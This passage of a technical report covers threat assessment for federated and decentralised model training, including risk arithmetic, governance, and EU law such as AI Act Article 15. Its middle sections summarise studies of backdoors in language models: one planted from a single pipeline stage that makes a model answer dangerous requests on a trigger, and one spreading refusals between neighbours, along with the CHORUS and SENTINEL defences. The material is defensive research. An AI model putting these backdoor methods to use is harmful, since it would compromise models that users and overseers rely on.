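For one hospital, the intruder has to break in (2%), want to poison the model (5%) and succeed (50%), which gives 0.05% a year. Suppose the route through the labelling contractor has a probability of 0.2% a year. The chance that at least one of the eleven routes (ten hospitals and the contractor) succeeds is $1 - 0.9995^{10} \times 0.998$, or about 0.7%. Rating only the easiest route would give 0.2% and miss more than two thirds of the risk.

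The calculation fails if the routes share a cause. Suppose all ten hospitals use training software from one supplier, which has a 1% chance of shipping a compromised release in a year. Each hospital's machine has a 90% chance of infection if that happens and a 2% chance if it doesn't, so its overall chance is about 2.9%. If the infections were independent, the chance of five or more infected hospitals, enough to defeat the median, would be about 1 in 230,000. With the shared supplier, it is about 1 in 100.

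A Bayesian network can represent this dependence. It links each event to its causes and stores the event's probability for every combination of those causes. It can also update these estimates with new evidence. If investigators find an infection at one hospital, the chance that the supplier shipped a compromised release rises from 1% to about 31%, and the chance of infection at each other hospital rises from 2.9% to about 30%.

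This approach needs more data. An event with ten possible causes, each present or absent, needs 1,024 probabilities unless the analyst can simplify it. For the median, only the number of compromised hospitals may matter, which reduces the 1,024 probabilities to 11. Hospital incident records might supply the rate of break-ins, and tests on a copy of the model could estimate how often a backdoor works. The share of intruders who would try to poison a triage model remains a guess, so the hospitals should enter it as a wide range and check how much the result changes.

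## Training with no central coordinator

The ratings so far apply to systems where a coordinator receives every update and can clip, compare or reject it. Some groups train without one, because they don't want a single company to run the server or because no member has a computer large enough for the whole model. Two designs make this possible. In neighbour averaging, each participant trains a complete model and averages it with the models of a few others. In pipeline training, each participant holds only some of the model's layers and passes intermediate results on.

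### Averaging with neighbours

Suppose the hospitals of Federation A dismiss the hosting company. They arrange themselves in a ring, and each hospital connects to the two next to it and the one opposite. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, describe the standard method, which has three steps per round. A hospital trains its model on its own data, sends the result to its neighbours, and averages the models it receives with its own:

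$$w_i^{t+1} = \frac{1}{4}\Big(\tilde{w}_i^{\,t} + \sum_{j \in N(i)} \tilde{w}_j^{\,t}\Big)$$

Here $\tilde{w}_i^{\,t}$ is hospital $i$'s model after its own training in round $t$, and $N(i)$ is the set of its three neighbours. Each of the ten hospitals now has a slightly different model. What one hospital learns reaches its neighbours in one round and the whole ring in three.

The intruder at the tenth hospital now supplies a quarter of each neighbour's average, up from a tenth of everyone's average with a coordinator. Assume the intruder ignores incoming models and keeps sending the same harmful one, and, for simplicity, that the other hospitals only average and don't train. The harmful model then makes up more than half of each neighbour's model after seven rounds and more than half of every hospital's after 13. With a coordinator, it would make up more than half of the shared model after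 seven rounds ($1 - 0.9^7 \approx 52\%$). Neighbour averaging therefore delays the harm to distant hospitals but doesn't prevent it. In practice, the honest hospitals' own training would counteract some of the harm.

### Passing examples through a pipeline

A pipeline divides the model into consecutive groups of layers, called stages. Stage $s$ takes the values $h_{s-1}$ from the stage before it and computes its own output, where $\theta_s$ stands for its parameters:

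$$h_s = f_s(h_{s-1};\, \theta_s)$$

The last stage computes the loss, and the corrections then travel backwards. If $g_s$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $h_s$, and $J_s$ is the matrix of derivatives of stage $s$'s output with respect to its input, the stage sends back

$$g_{s-1} = J_s^{\top} g_s$$

Each stage uses $h_{s-1}$ and $g_s$ to adjust its own parameters. If stage 2 of 4 is hostile, stages 3 and 4 train on the $h_2$ it computed, and stage 1 trains on the $g_1$ it computed. One hostile participant can thus influence every parameter in the model, including those it never sees.

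Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe a seven-stage pipeline that runs over ordinary internet connections, with several computers holding copies of each stage. A program called a trainer, which has no parameters of its own, sends each example to one computer per stage and carries the result to the next. Each example requires 28 transfers, because the trainer sends data to each of the seven stages and receives a result back, then does the same in a second pass for the gradients. Every 20 training steps, the copies of a stage average 5% of their parameters so that they don't drift apart.

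### Who trains language models this way

The table lists four language models that groups have trained over the internet. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model reads.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Approved participants |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants |
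| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Anyone with suitable hardware |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | Anyone with suitable hardware |

Avraham and colleagues used their pipeline to train Pluralis-8B. Contributors ran 330 nodes over 40 days, mostly on consumer graphics cards. Avraham and colleagues concede that the run "was not decentralized". The company behind it, Pluralis Research, decided who could join, ran the first and last stages, and computed the averages within the other stages. The paper also states that no single party ever has all the parameters, which describes the contributors better than the company. The company's own nodes regularly saved copies of the stages and could presumably have supplied the whole model.

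*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that each participant trained a complete copy of the model, rather than one stage of a pipeline, on at least eight high-end data-centre GPUs and uploaded a compressed update. A validator scored the updates by how much they lowered the loss on small batches of text, and chose which ones to include. The participants then downloaded those updates and computed the average themselves instead of relying on a server, but the validator still did much of a coordinator's work.

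The record for model size is disputed. 0G Labs (2026) claims in a press release that it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025 with a method that included a pipeline. Such runs are still exceptions. The Decentralization Research Center finds in *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (October 2026) that training at the largest scale remains concentrated.

### What changes in the assessment

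| | With a coordinator | Neighbour averaging | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model as an asset | One version that everyone receives | One version per participant | Separate parts on different machines |
| Who sees what a participant has changed | The coordinator, unless masking hides it | Partly, its neighbours | At most, the other holders of the same stage |
| Trust boundaries | One per client, so 10 in Federation A | One per link, so 15 in the ring | One at every handover between parties |
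| What an attacker may hold | Data and a copy of the model | Data and a copy of the model | A few layers and no data |
| Where anyone can apply an aggregation rule | At the coordinator | Separately at each participant | Only among copies of the same stage |

In the ring, each hospital sends its individual model, which only the hosting company used to see, to three other hospitals. To isolate the hospital's update, a neighbour also needs the model from which the hospital started the round. That starting model was the average of four models, and a single neighbour knows only two of them. If all three neighbours collude, they know all four and can recover the update exactly by subtraction. Adding neighbours makes this collusion harder but also gives more organisations a copy of the model to study.

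Less information is also available for defending against poisoning. A hospital that takes the median of its four models can tolerate one dishonest neighbour, whereas the coordinator's median could tolerate four dishonest hospitals out of ten. There is no obvious way to apply norm clipping in a pipeline, because each participant sends intermediate values and gradients to other stages but keeps the changes to its parameters on its own machine. Proofs of computation could check those changes in principle, but they are far too slow for models of this size.

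Evidence is also harder to collect. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that Pluralis had no privileged way to inspect a contributor's machine. It relied on the public messages nodes used to find one another and on measurements each node reported about itself. The public messages expired quickly, so a separate monitor had to save them. The software also shut down any node that repeatedly failed to take part in averaging. This helps with broken machines, but an attacker could alter the software to remove the rule. To guard against this, Pluralis checked that each new node was running an unmodified version. It also issued short-lived credentials, which it could refuse to renew.

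### A backdoor from one stage of a pipeline

An attacker who holds only a few of a model's middle layers has no training examples to poison and never sees the finished answers. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such an attacker could still plant a backdoor. The researchers split a 1-billion-parameter language model into four equal stages, gave the attacker control of one, and fine-tuned the model on conversations about finance. The backdoor was meant to make the model comply with dangerous requests only if they contained a trigger.

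With the trigger, the share of answers that a separate safety model rated safe fell from 80% to 6%. The backdoored model's loss on finance conversations barely changed, so an ordinary test of its usefulness would not have revealed the attack. After Ersoy and colleagues gave the finished model further safety training, the backdoor still worked on about 60% of the dangerous requests.

Even without an attack, the model answered only 80% of these requests safely. The experiment also covered only one small model, one dataset and one position for the attacker in the pipeline. The attacker knew the original model and which layers it controlled. In a pipeline like the one for Pluralis-8B, honest copies of a stage might dilute the effect of a hostile copy, but in this experiment each stage ran on a single node. Ersoy and colleagues left defences for later work.

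*SENTINEL* (2026) proposes a defence for pipelines, because robust aggregation rules don't carry over to values that pass from one stage to the next. It detects corrupted messages using running averages of these values. In its experiments, training succeeded with models of up to 4 billion parameters and up to 176 workers. The defence may be less effective against a backdoor that stays inactive during training, because if the model behaves almost normally on the training examples, the values between its stages may look normal too. Finding out would require testing the defence against such a backdoor.

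### A backdoor that spreads between neighbours

In a September 2026 paper, Biswas and colleagues studied the same kind of threat in neighbour averaging. They simulated 16 nodes, each with three neighbours, and made one node an attacker. The nodes fine-tuned a language model for 24 rounds by exchanging adapters, the small sets of added parameters that LoRA trains. The backdoor made a model refuse any request that contained a trigger. The study used two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and two instruction datasets.

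Without a defence, the attacker's neighbours ended up refusing an average of 48% to 63% of requests containing the trigger, although none of them had trained on a poisoned example. In one of the four combinations of model and data, the worst-affected honest node looked normal for about twelve rounds before its refusals rose sharply to 78%, so testing it only early in training would have missed the attack.

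The paper's defence, CHORUS, has each node test an adapter before averaging it. One test measures how readily the adapter copies a refusal that appears as an example in its prompt. All the nodes that received the adapter share their scores and vote. The other test checks for a refusal sentence that the adapter has memorised but the receiver's own adapter hasn't. A node rejects an adapter that fails either test.

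With CHORUS, the attack's average success rate among the attacker's neighbours was at most 2.2%, close to the rate with a defence given the attacker's identity in advance. Nodes rejected at most 4.7% of honest adapters, while an older detector that compares adapters with one another rejected more than a third. CHORUS also caught an attacker that had trained its adapter to pass the first test. The adapter failed that test in the early rounds, and the attacker's neighbours excluded it in round 5. When they checked again in round 15, the adapter passed the first test but failed the second. Running time was three to four times as long with CHORUS.

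The result requires an honest majority in every neighbourhood, which is a much stronger condition than an honest majority overall. If each participant has three neighbours, at most one of the three can be dishonest. In the hospitals' ring, 20 of the 45 possible pairs of dishonest hospitals have a neighbour in common. Such a pair could outvote that neighbour's third neighbour and make it reject an honest hospital's model, even though eight of the ten hospitals are honest.

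A larger network makes a violation more likely. If 10% of participants are dishonest and links are random, the chance that at least two of one participant's three neighbours are dishonest is

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 2.8\%$$

In a network of 1,000 participants, about 28 would have mostly dishonest neighbours. With nine neighbours each instead of three, the expected number falls to about one, but each participant has three times as many adapters to test. An attacker who can choose where to connect doesn't have to rely on chance and could surround one target.

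CHORUS also assumes that a participant can contact the other recipients of the same adapter. The attackers in the study outwardly followed the protocol. An attacker who sent each neighbour a different version of the adapter might split the vote, although recipients could detect this by comparing signed hashes. The study covered only backdoors that cause refusals. Both CHORUS tests check for refusals, so they might miss a backdoor like the one in the pipeline experiment, which made a model answer when it should have refused. They also don't apply to an X-ray model that produces no text.

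### Whether one assessment can cover a system with no operator

An assessor should first check that the system really has no operator. Pluralis controlled admission and could withdraw credentials, so it could commission an ordinary assessment of its run. An assessment of Covenant-72B could similarly start with its validator, but the hospitals' ring has no one in a comparable role.

Beyer says that most threat-modelling methods assume a single organisation owns the system. His method, TRACE, drops this assumption, but a senior reviewer still has to approve the scope, the model of the system and the ranking of threats. The hospitals would first have to agree on a reviewer and give that person access to all ten sites.

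They could then produce a single assessment of the rules that everyone follows, covering the common software, the map of links and the number of dishonest participants that the checks can tolerate. TRACE also calls for critical invariants, which are properties that must always hold. One for the ring might be that no hospital supplies more than a quarter of another's average, which each hospital can enforce for its own model. Another might be that no hospital has two dishonest neighbours, but nobody can verify that, because a dishonest hospital won't identify itself.

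Rating each hospital separately would be more useful than giving the whole system a single risk rating, because the risk differs between hospitals. A hospital next to the intruder receives the harmful model directly and may need to act within a few rounds. One on the far side of the ring receives a diluted version later, from honest neighbours.

A purely local rating has the opposite fault and understates the risk. Suppose again that each hospital has an independent 2% chance per year of an intrusion. A hospital that considers only its three neighbours would estimate a 5.9% chance that at least one suffers an intrusion ($1 - 0.98^3$). But a backdoor can reach it from any of the nine other hospitals, and the chance that at least one of those suffers an intrusion is 16.6% ($1 - 0.98^9$).

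| | A hospital in the ring | A contributor to a pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Can assess alone | What its own model reveals to neighbours, how incoming models behave, and how its own model performs on its patients | Whether the software is safe to run and what its open network connection exposes |
| Needs others to assess | Which hospitals are linked, whether they share suppliers, and whether distant hospitals check what they receive | Who runs the other stages and what the complete model does |
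| Can do without permission | Reject a model, limit a neighbour's influence or cut a link | Stop contributing |

The hospital is better placed because it has a complete model to test. The pipeline contributor has only a few layers, so it can't tell whether it is helping to build a backdoored model. Whoever receives the assembled model can test it, but may have no record of which participant changed which stage.

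The hospitals can improve on ten separate assessments if the two on each link exchange short statements of what they send, what they check on arrival and what evidence they keep. The ring's 15 links would produce 30 statements, and comparing the two for each link would show where each hospital assumed the other did the checking. The intruder's hospital would submit three of these statements, and its neighbours could confirm only the parts they can observe.

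## Who owns the risk and when it must be reassessed

Unlike the ring of hospitals, Federation A in its original form has a hosting company that could commission one assessment for everyone. But the company can't secure a hospital's training machine, and it has no patients of its own. After the assessment, someone still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it isn't obvious who should.

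### Risk owners and risk acceptance

ISO Guide 73 (2009), a risk management vocabulary, defines a risk owner as a "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage a risk" and risk acceptance as an "informed decision to take a particular risk". A company that trains a model on its own data usually has the accountability and authority to manage the risk and the information to decide whether to accept it.

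In Federation A, different organizations control the risk and answer for its consequences. The tenth hospital has authority over its training machine and knows how weak the machine's security is. The other nine hospitals answer to their own patients, who would wait too long for care if a backdoor reached the shared model. The hosting company can limit the effect of any single update, but it can't repair the machine.

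The hospital that can reduce the risk also gets little of the benefit. If $n$ hospitals share the losses from an attack equally, a hospital that considers only its own losses will pay for a control only if

$$c < \frac{\Delta p \cdot L}{n}$$

where $c$ is the yearly cost of the control, $\Delta p$ is the amount by which it lowers the yearly probability of a successful attack, and $L$ is the total loss. The federation as a whole gains whenever $c < \Delta p \cdot L$.

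Suppose the tenth hospital has a 10% chance per year that an intruder takes over its training machine, and better security would lower this to 2%. As in the earlier estimate, one intruder in 20 tries to poison the model, half of the attempts succeed, and a success costs $10 million. The better security saves the ten hospitals $20,000 a year on average, but only $2,000 of that goes to the tenth hospital. If the security costs $12,000 a year, the tenth hospital won't buy it alone. If all ten split the bill equally, each pays $1,200 a year and saves $2,000.

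The real incentive is stronger because the same security also protects the hospital's other systems. But the other nine can offer to pay only if they know about the weakness.

The tenth hospital's managers can accept a risk to their own patients, but they have no authority to accept it for patients at the other nine hospitals. Those hospitals can't make an informed decision about a weakness that the tenth hasn't disclosed.

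| Risk in Federation A | Who can reduce it most | Who suffers | Who has to accept what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A backdoor comes from the tenth hospital | The tenth hospital | Patients of all ten hospitals | Each hospital, for its own patients |
| A labelling contractor falsifies labels for four hospitals | The contractor and those four hospitals | Patients of all ten hospitals | Each hospital, for its own patients |
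| An employee of the hosting company searches updates | The hosting company | The hospital that sent them, and its patients | Each hospital, for its own updates |
| A model file runs code on the coordinator | The hosting company | The company and all ten hospitals | Each of them, for its own systems and patients |

If every hospital has to accept every risk, any one of them can stop the project. Under majority voting, an outvoted hospital must either carry a risk it refused or leave, and the hosting company may still hold its old updates after it leaves. The hospitals could instead name one person to manage each risk, vote on shared settings such as the clipping limit, and have each hospital formally accept the risk to its own patients.

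Risk ownership is simpler to assign in Federation B. The keyboard company sets the clipping limit, samples the phones and releases the model, so it should own the risk of poisoning. The million phone owners can't negotiate with the company, and they don't make an informed decision about backdoors by agreeing to its terms of service.

### What the participants have to agree on

Kotevska and colleagues recommend that a federation show evidence of readiness in five areas before it grows: its purpose, its agreements, its data, the reasons for its controls, and its ability to run and recover. If there is a gap in any area, the federation should plan a fix or wait to expand. The operating agreement should settle who is accountable, who approves what, and on what terms the participants work together. In regulated fields, settling these terms often determines when a project can start.

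Their evidence comes mostly from US Department of Energy laboratories, which share a security model and often the same software. Their security advice focuses on leaks and on whether code is safe to run, so ten hospitals would have to add their own terms on poisoning. The rules below are invented examples of what an agreement would need to settle.

| Term | Possible rule for Federation A | Difficulty |
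|---|---|---|
| Minimum controls | Training machines run only signed software and have no email or web access | A small hospital may lack the staff |
| Evidence | An outside auditor tests each machine every year and reports a pass or a fail | The full findings would help an attacker |
| Logging | The hosting company keeps every signed update until a year after training ends | Stored updates can leak patient data |
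| Incident notice | A hospital that suspects an intrusion stops sending updates at once and tells the others within four hours | Early suspicions are often wrong |
| Exclusion | Three hospitals together can suspend another for a week, but expulsion takes seven votes | Unusual patients can look like an attack |
| Rollback | Everyone returns to the last version from before the first suspect round | Nine innocent hospitals have to train again |
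| Liability | A hospital that broke a minimum control pays up to a fixed limit, and a joint fund pays the rest | Nobody may be able to prove who caused the damage |

The deadline for incident notice should depend on how fast an attack works. EU data-protection law generally gives an organisation 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the authorities, and the hospitals might copy that deadline into their contract. At one round an hour, that deadline would allow 72 more rounds of training, almost as many as the 75 that the slow backdoor in *RoFL* needed to succeed half the time.

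Suspension can also harm privacy, because when one participant leaves alone, its departure can reveal whose data has gone, even under secure aggregation. The remedy proposed for MELLODDY is to let participants leave only in groups, which is too slow for hospitals that suspect an intruder. They could instead pause training for everyone while they investigate, though this would cause some delay.

Liability is easier to settle if it depends on whether a hospital met the minimum controls. An auditor can establish that a hospital ran unsigned software, even when no investigator can trace the backdoor to that hospital. The penalty should be lower for a hospital that reports its own breach, because otherwise hospitals have a reason to stay silent.

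It is similarly hard to prove who leaked a model. Kotevska and colleagues describe a watermarking tool that traces a leaked model to the client that leaked it. The tool is expected to give near-perfect results in a demonstration with ten clients and small photographs, but they also say nobody has validated tracing a leak to the responsible participant at the largest scale.

Someone has to vouch for the training program too. If each hospital reviews it alone, the hospitals duplicate work and reach different conclusions. A single central reviewer would be a bottleneck, and everyone would have to trust it. Kotevska and colleagues prefer a system in which publishers and several reviewers sign each program, a shared hub distributes it with the signatures, and each site decides which reviewers to trust. Shared standards for the signatures and trust policies don't exist yet, so participants would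 have to work out the details themselves.

Horst, Loustalot and colleagues (2025), who work for medical regulators and a health-data company, tested federated training across the Swiss, Danish and US agencies using synthetic reports of device failures. *Federated learning*, their paper, raises issues that a security team might overlook. Each participant needs its own legal basis for processing personal data, and the joint project must comply as a whole. The participants also need to agree on who owns the model. They should keep revisiting what counts as good enough performance, because their expectations can differ if they agree on it only once, at the start.

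### What carmakers and suppliers have learned

The car industry has dealt with shared risk for longer. A car contains control units from many suppliers, and the manufacturer can't assess the car without knowing how those units work, but a supplier's risk assessment is sensitive. UN Regulation 155 nevertheless requires manufacturers to manage risks throughout the supply chain and keep their own assessment current.

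In *Gap analysis of ISO/SAE 21434*, Grimm, Lautenbach and colleagues (2023) drew on their own projects and on discussions with practitioners from at least seven automotive companies. They found that the standard didn't settle whether the supplier, the customer or both should do the assessment, how much they should share, or how to update the results later. They proposed a permanent process that controls who can see which parts of an assessment. An interface agreement between the companies specifies what they share and which method they use, and it stays in effect after development ends.

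A supplier doesn't have to disclose everything under such an agreement. It may need to share only the operating conditions it assumed and the steps it expects an attacker to take. For example, the tenth hospital could keep its list of software flaws private but state that it relies on the hosting company to detect harmful updates. If the company stated that it assumed hospitals check their labels, comparing the two statements would show that nobody had planned for an intruder who relabels X-rays.

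*An Orchestration Model for TARA across Vehicle Manufacturers and Suppliers* (Song, Woo and colleagues, 2026) adds a step in which the manufacturer re-rates the supplier's damage scenarios for the whole car. The new rating depends on the type of vehicle, its backup systems and the rules in the country of sale. In the paper's example, the supplier of a rear-wheel control unit rates unintended acceleration as severe. The manufacturer lowers this to major because the car's central computer can detect the fault and limit it. The manufacturer also raises the rating for a failed software update from negligible to major.

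Ratings would differ between hospitals for similar reasons. The tenth hospital might rate a backdoor as moderate because its radiologists read every X-ray within two hours, while a hospital with a two-day backlog would probably rate the same backdoor as severe.

The manufacturer also checks risks that one supplier passes to another. If the control unit relies on another unit to block forged messages, someone has to confirm that the other unit does so.

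The evidence for this model is limited. Song and colleagues applied it to an imaginary car, and the example isn't entirely consistent, because they rated the impact of tampering with the same data as major at one step and moderate at a later one. They asked 12 experts to rate the model on a five-point scale. The seven from suppliers gave it 3.87 on average, and only 3.43 for efficiency, while the three consultants gave it 4.69. None of the experts worked for a vehicle manufacturer, which would have to run the process.

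Car supply chains differ from Federation A in three ways. A car manufacturer has overall responsibility for the car and can't sell it until an authority approves it, so the manufacturer has a reason to chase missing information and the power to demand it. Federation A has no such party unless the hospitals create one. A manufacturer can also test a sample of a part before building it into cars, whereas a hospital sends a new update every round, computed from data that nobody else can see. Finally, the hospitals depend on one another's updates for the safety of their own patients, and car suppliers don't depend on one another's parts in the same way.

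ISO/SAE 21434 defines an incident as a "situation in the field". Grimm and colleagues point out that this could exclude anything that happens during development, which is when an attacker poisons a model. They propose a broader definition that includes violations of an organisation's security policy, and the hospitals would do better to use it.

### What should trigger a new assessment

Grimm and colleagues explain how new information should change an existing assessment. If someone discovers a weakness on a known attack path, the analysts rate the path's feasibility again. If the weakness fits no known path, the analysts have overlooked a threat and need to add it. An incident that matches a known damage scenario may change that scenario's impact rating, and one that matches none requires a new scenario.

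| Trigger | What it can change | First response |
|---|---|---|
| A participant joins or leaves | Each client's weight, the number of attackers the defences tolerate, and what the sum reveals | Recalculate these before the next round |
| A new aggregation rule | Resistance to poisoning, and the privacy of updates | Reassess both, even if only one was the reason for the change |
| A change in sampling | How often an attacker takes part, and with how much weight | Repeat the selection calculations |
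| A vulnerability in the framework | The feasibility of every attack that could use it | Install the fix or pause training |
| An unexplained shift in updates | The likelihood that an attack is under way | Hold back the suspect updates and investigate |

Small changes in membership can alter the risk. With ten hospitals, Krum tolerates three dishonest ones. If two honest hospitals leave, it tolerates only two, and each remaining hospital's weight in a plain average rises from 10% to 12.5%. A new member also brings its suppliers, so the assessor should check whether it uses the same labelling contractor as the others.

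A new aggregation rule that reduces one risk can increase another. Suppose the hospitals replace averaging with Krum to resist poisoning. Krum keeps a single hospital's update each round, so the difference between the new model and the old one is exactly that update. Every hospital receives both models and can search the update for patient data, though it may not know which hospital sent it. A reassessment that covered only poisoning would miss this privacy risk.

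A change in sampling is just as easy to misjudge. If Federation B cut its sample from 1,000 phones per round to 100, the chance that at least one of 100 compromised phones takes part in a given round would fall from 9.5% to 1%. But each selected phone could move the model ten times as far under the same clipping limit. These two effects cancel out on average over a long training run, but an attack that needs only one well-timed round becomes less likely and more harmful. The noise that differential privacy adds to the average would also be ten times as large.

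When a framework vulnerability appears, the federation shouldn't use the published severity score to decide whether to reassess. The score can be lower because of an obstacle that participants don't face, as with the NVIDIA FLARE flaws.

A new X-ray machine can change a hospital's updates as much as an intruder does, so shifts in updates need some filtering. If a monitoring tool wrongly flags one honest update in 1,000, ten hospitals will produce about ten false alarms over 1,000 rounds. Grimm and colleagues recommend ranking such signals by urgency and argue that containing an incident can matter more than first finding the flaw behind it. Under secure aggregation, the coordinator can see a shift only in the sum of the updates, so each hospital would have to check its own.

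The agreement should name the person who decides whether a trigger has occurred and specify whether training stops in the meantime. It should also set a date for a review that takes place even if nothing seems to have changed, because a federation that monitors badly will record few triggers.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes the most direct legal duty to address poisoning. It applies to high-risk AI systems, and compliance is mainly the job of the provider, roughly the party that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning (manipulating the training data) and model poisoning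 (here, manipulating "pre-trained components used in training").

The article doesn't mention federated training. Recital 69 of the Act describes the method without naming it, but treats it as a privacy measure that allows training on data without copying it. Horst and colleagues conclude that the Act doesn't explicitly regulate federated learning but does cover AI systems that use it.

These definitions clearly cover only some of the attacks by the intruder at the tenth hospital. Relabelling X-rays is clearly data poisoning, but multiplying an update by ten manipulates neither the training data nor, on an ordinary reading, a pre-trained component. A dishonest hospital may also not count as a third party, because it is an authorised participant. A provider would be unwise to rely on these gaps, because the list of attacks may not be complete and the article also requires robustness in general.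 Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also find shortcomings in the article when they compare it with machine learning research.

Article 15 doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of the product laws in Annex I. The later date applies to Federation A's triage model if it needs an outside assessment as a medical device. Federation B's keyboard is unlikely to be high-risk.

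The same regulation could narrow the duty further. By August 2027 the European Commission has to specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, and it may limit Articles 9 to 15 for those products. Systems in use before the compliance deadline are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. It isn't clear whether a new aggregation rule would be a significant change. If it were, hospitals with an exempt model would have a reason to avoid replacing plain averaging with a safer rule.

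The Act also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies models, tools, services, components or processes for it. Under Article 25(4), the agreement must specify what information, technical access and help the provider will get. The 2026 regulation made breaches of this duty subject to fines. Recital 88 of the Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, includes model training and retraining among the things such parties supply, so a hospital that sends updates might be a supplier.

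Federated training doesn't fit these roles neatly. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) describes real supply chains as often more complex and changeable than the Act's fixed roles. If the hosting company offers the model under its own name, it is probably the provider, and the ten hospitals are its suppliers. If every hospital puts the model into service under its own name, there may be ten providers that supply one another. A separate contract between each pair of the eleven parties would mean 55 contracts, so one joint agreement is more practical.

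Anyone who publishes tools under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the duty to sign, and several federated-learning frameworks are published this way. Their developers therefore have no duty under this article to help the hospitals after a vulnerability appears.

### Other laws and standards

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 covers hardware and software products that connect to other devices or networks. It makes the manufacturer responsible for assessing cybersecurity risks and handling vulnerabilities. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. The Act has no rules specific to federated training.

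Under the 2026 regulation, a high-risk AI system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act. This won't help Federation A if its model is a medical device, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes products under the EU's medical-device regulation. The Cyber Resilience Act would apply to Federation B's keyboard app. It is less certain to apply to the coordinator, because it covers remote processing only if the product would lose one of its functions without that processing, and the keyboard can suggest words without further training.

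The other documents are voluntary unless a contract or another law requires them. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, published in 2025, is the most useful here because it deals with federated learning directly. It classifies attacks and defences but does not assign responsibility for them. NIST's Cyber AI Profile, released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies the agency's general cybersecurity framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. It leaves responsibility with the organisation that adopts it, but does not settle who is responsible when eleven organisations share a system.

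The European standard ETSI EN 304 223 sets baseline security requirements for AI and divides duties among developers, system operators and data custodians (the parties that control data and its integrity). A hospital in Federation A would be a custodian of its X-rays, an operator of the finished model and arguably one of its developers.

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), a standard for managing AI within an organisation, requires a new risk assessment at planned intervals and whenever significant changes occur. It also calls for the organisation to allocate responsibilities among its partners and suppliers. The hospitals could base their joint agreement on this standard, but a certificate for one hospital would not cover the other nine. ISO/IEC 27090, which was still a draft in 2025, gives more specific guidance on security threats to AI.

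| Document | Legal force | Federated training | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not named | Mainly the provider |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Binding, with most duties from December 2027 | No specific rules | Mainly the manufacturer |
| NIST taxonomy | Voluntary | Covered directly | Nobody |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Voluntary, draft of December 2025 | Not one of its three focus areas | The organisation that adopts it |
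| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary | No separate role for a client | Developers, operators and data custodians |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with certification | No specific control | The certified organisation |

The documents also use "model poisoning" in different senses. NIST includes malicious updates from clients in a federation, while Article 15 limits the term to pre-trained components. If the hospitals copied the legal definition into their agreement, a hospital that sent a manipulated update could argue that it had not broken the rule on model poisoning.
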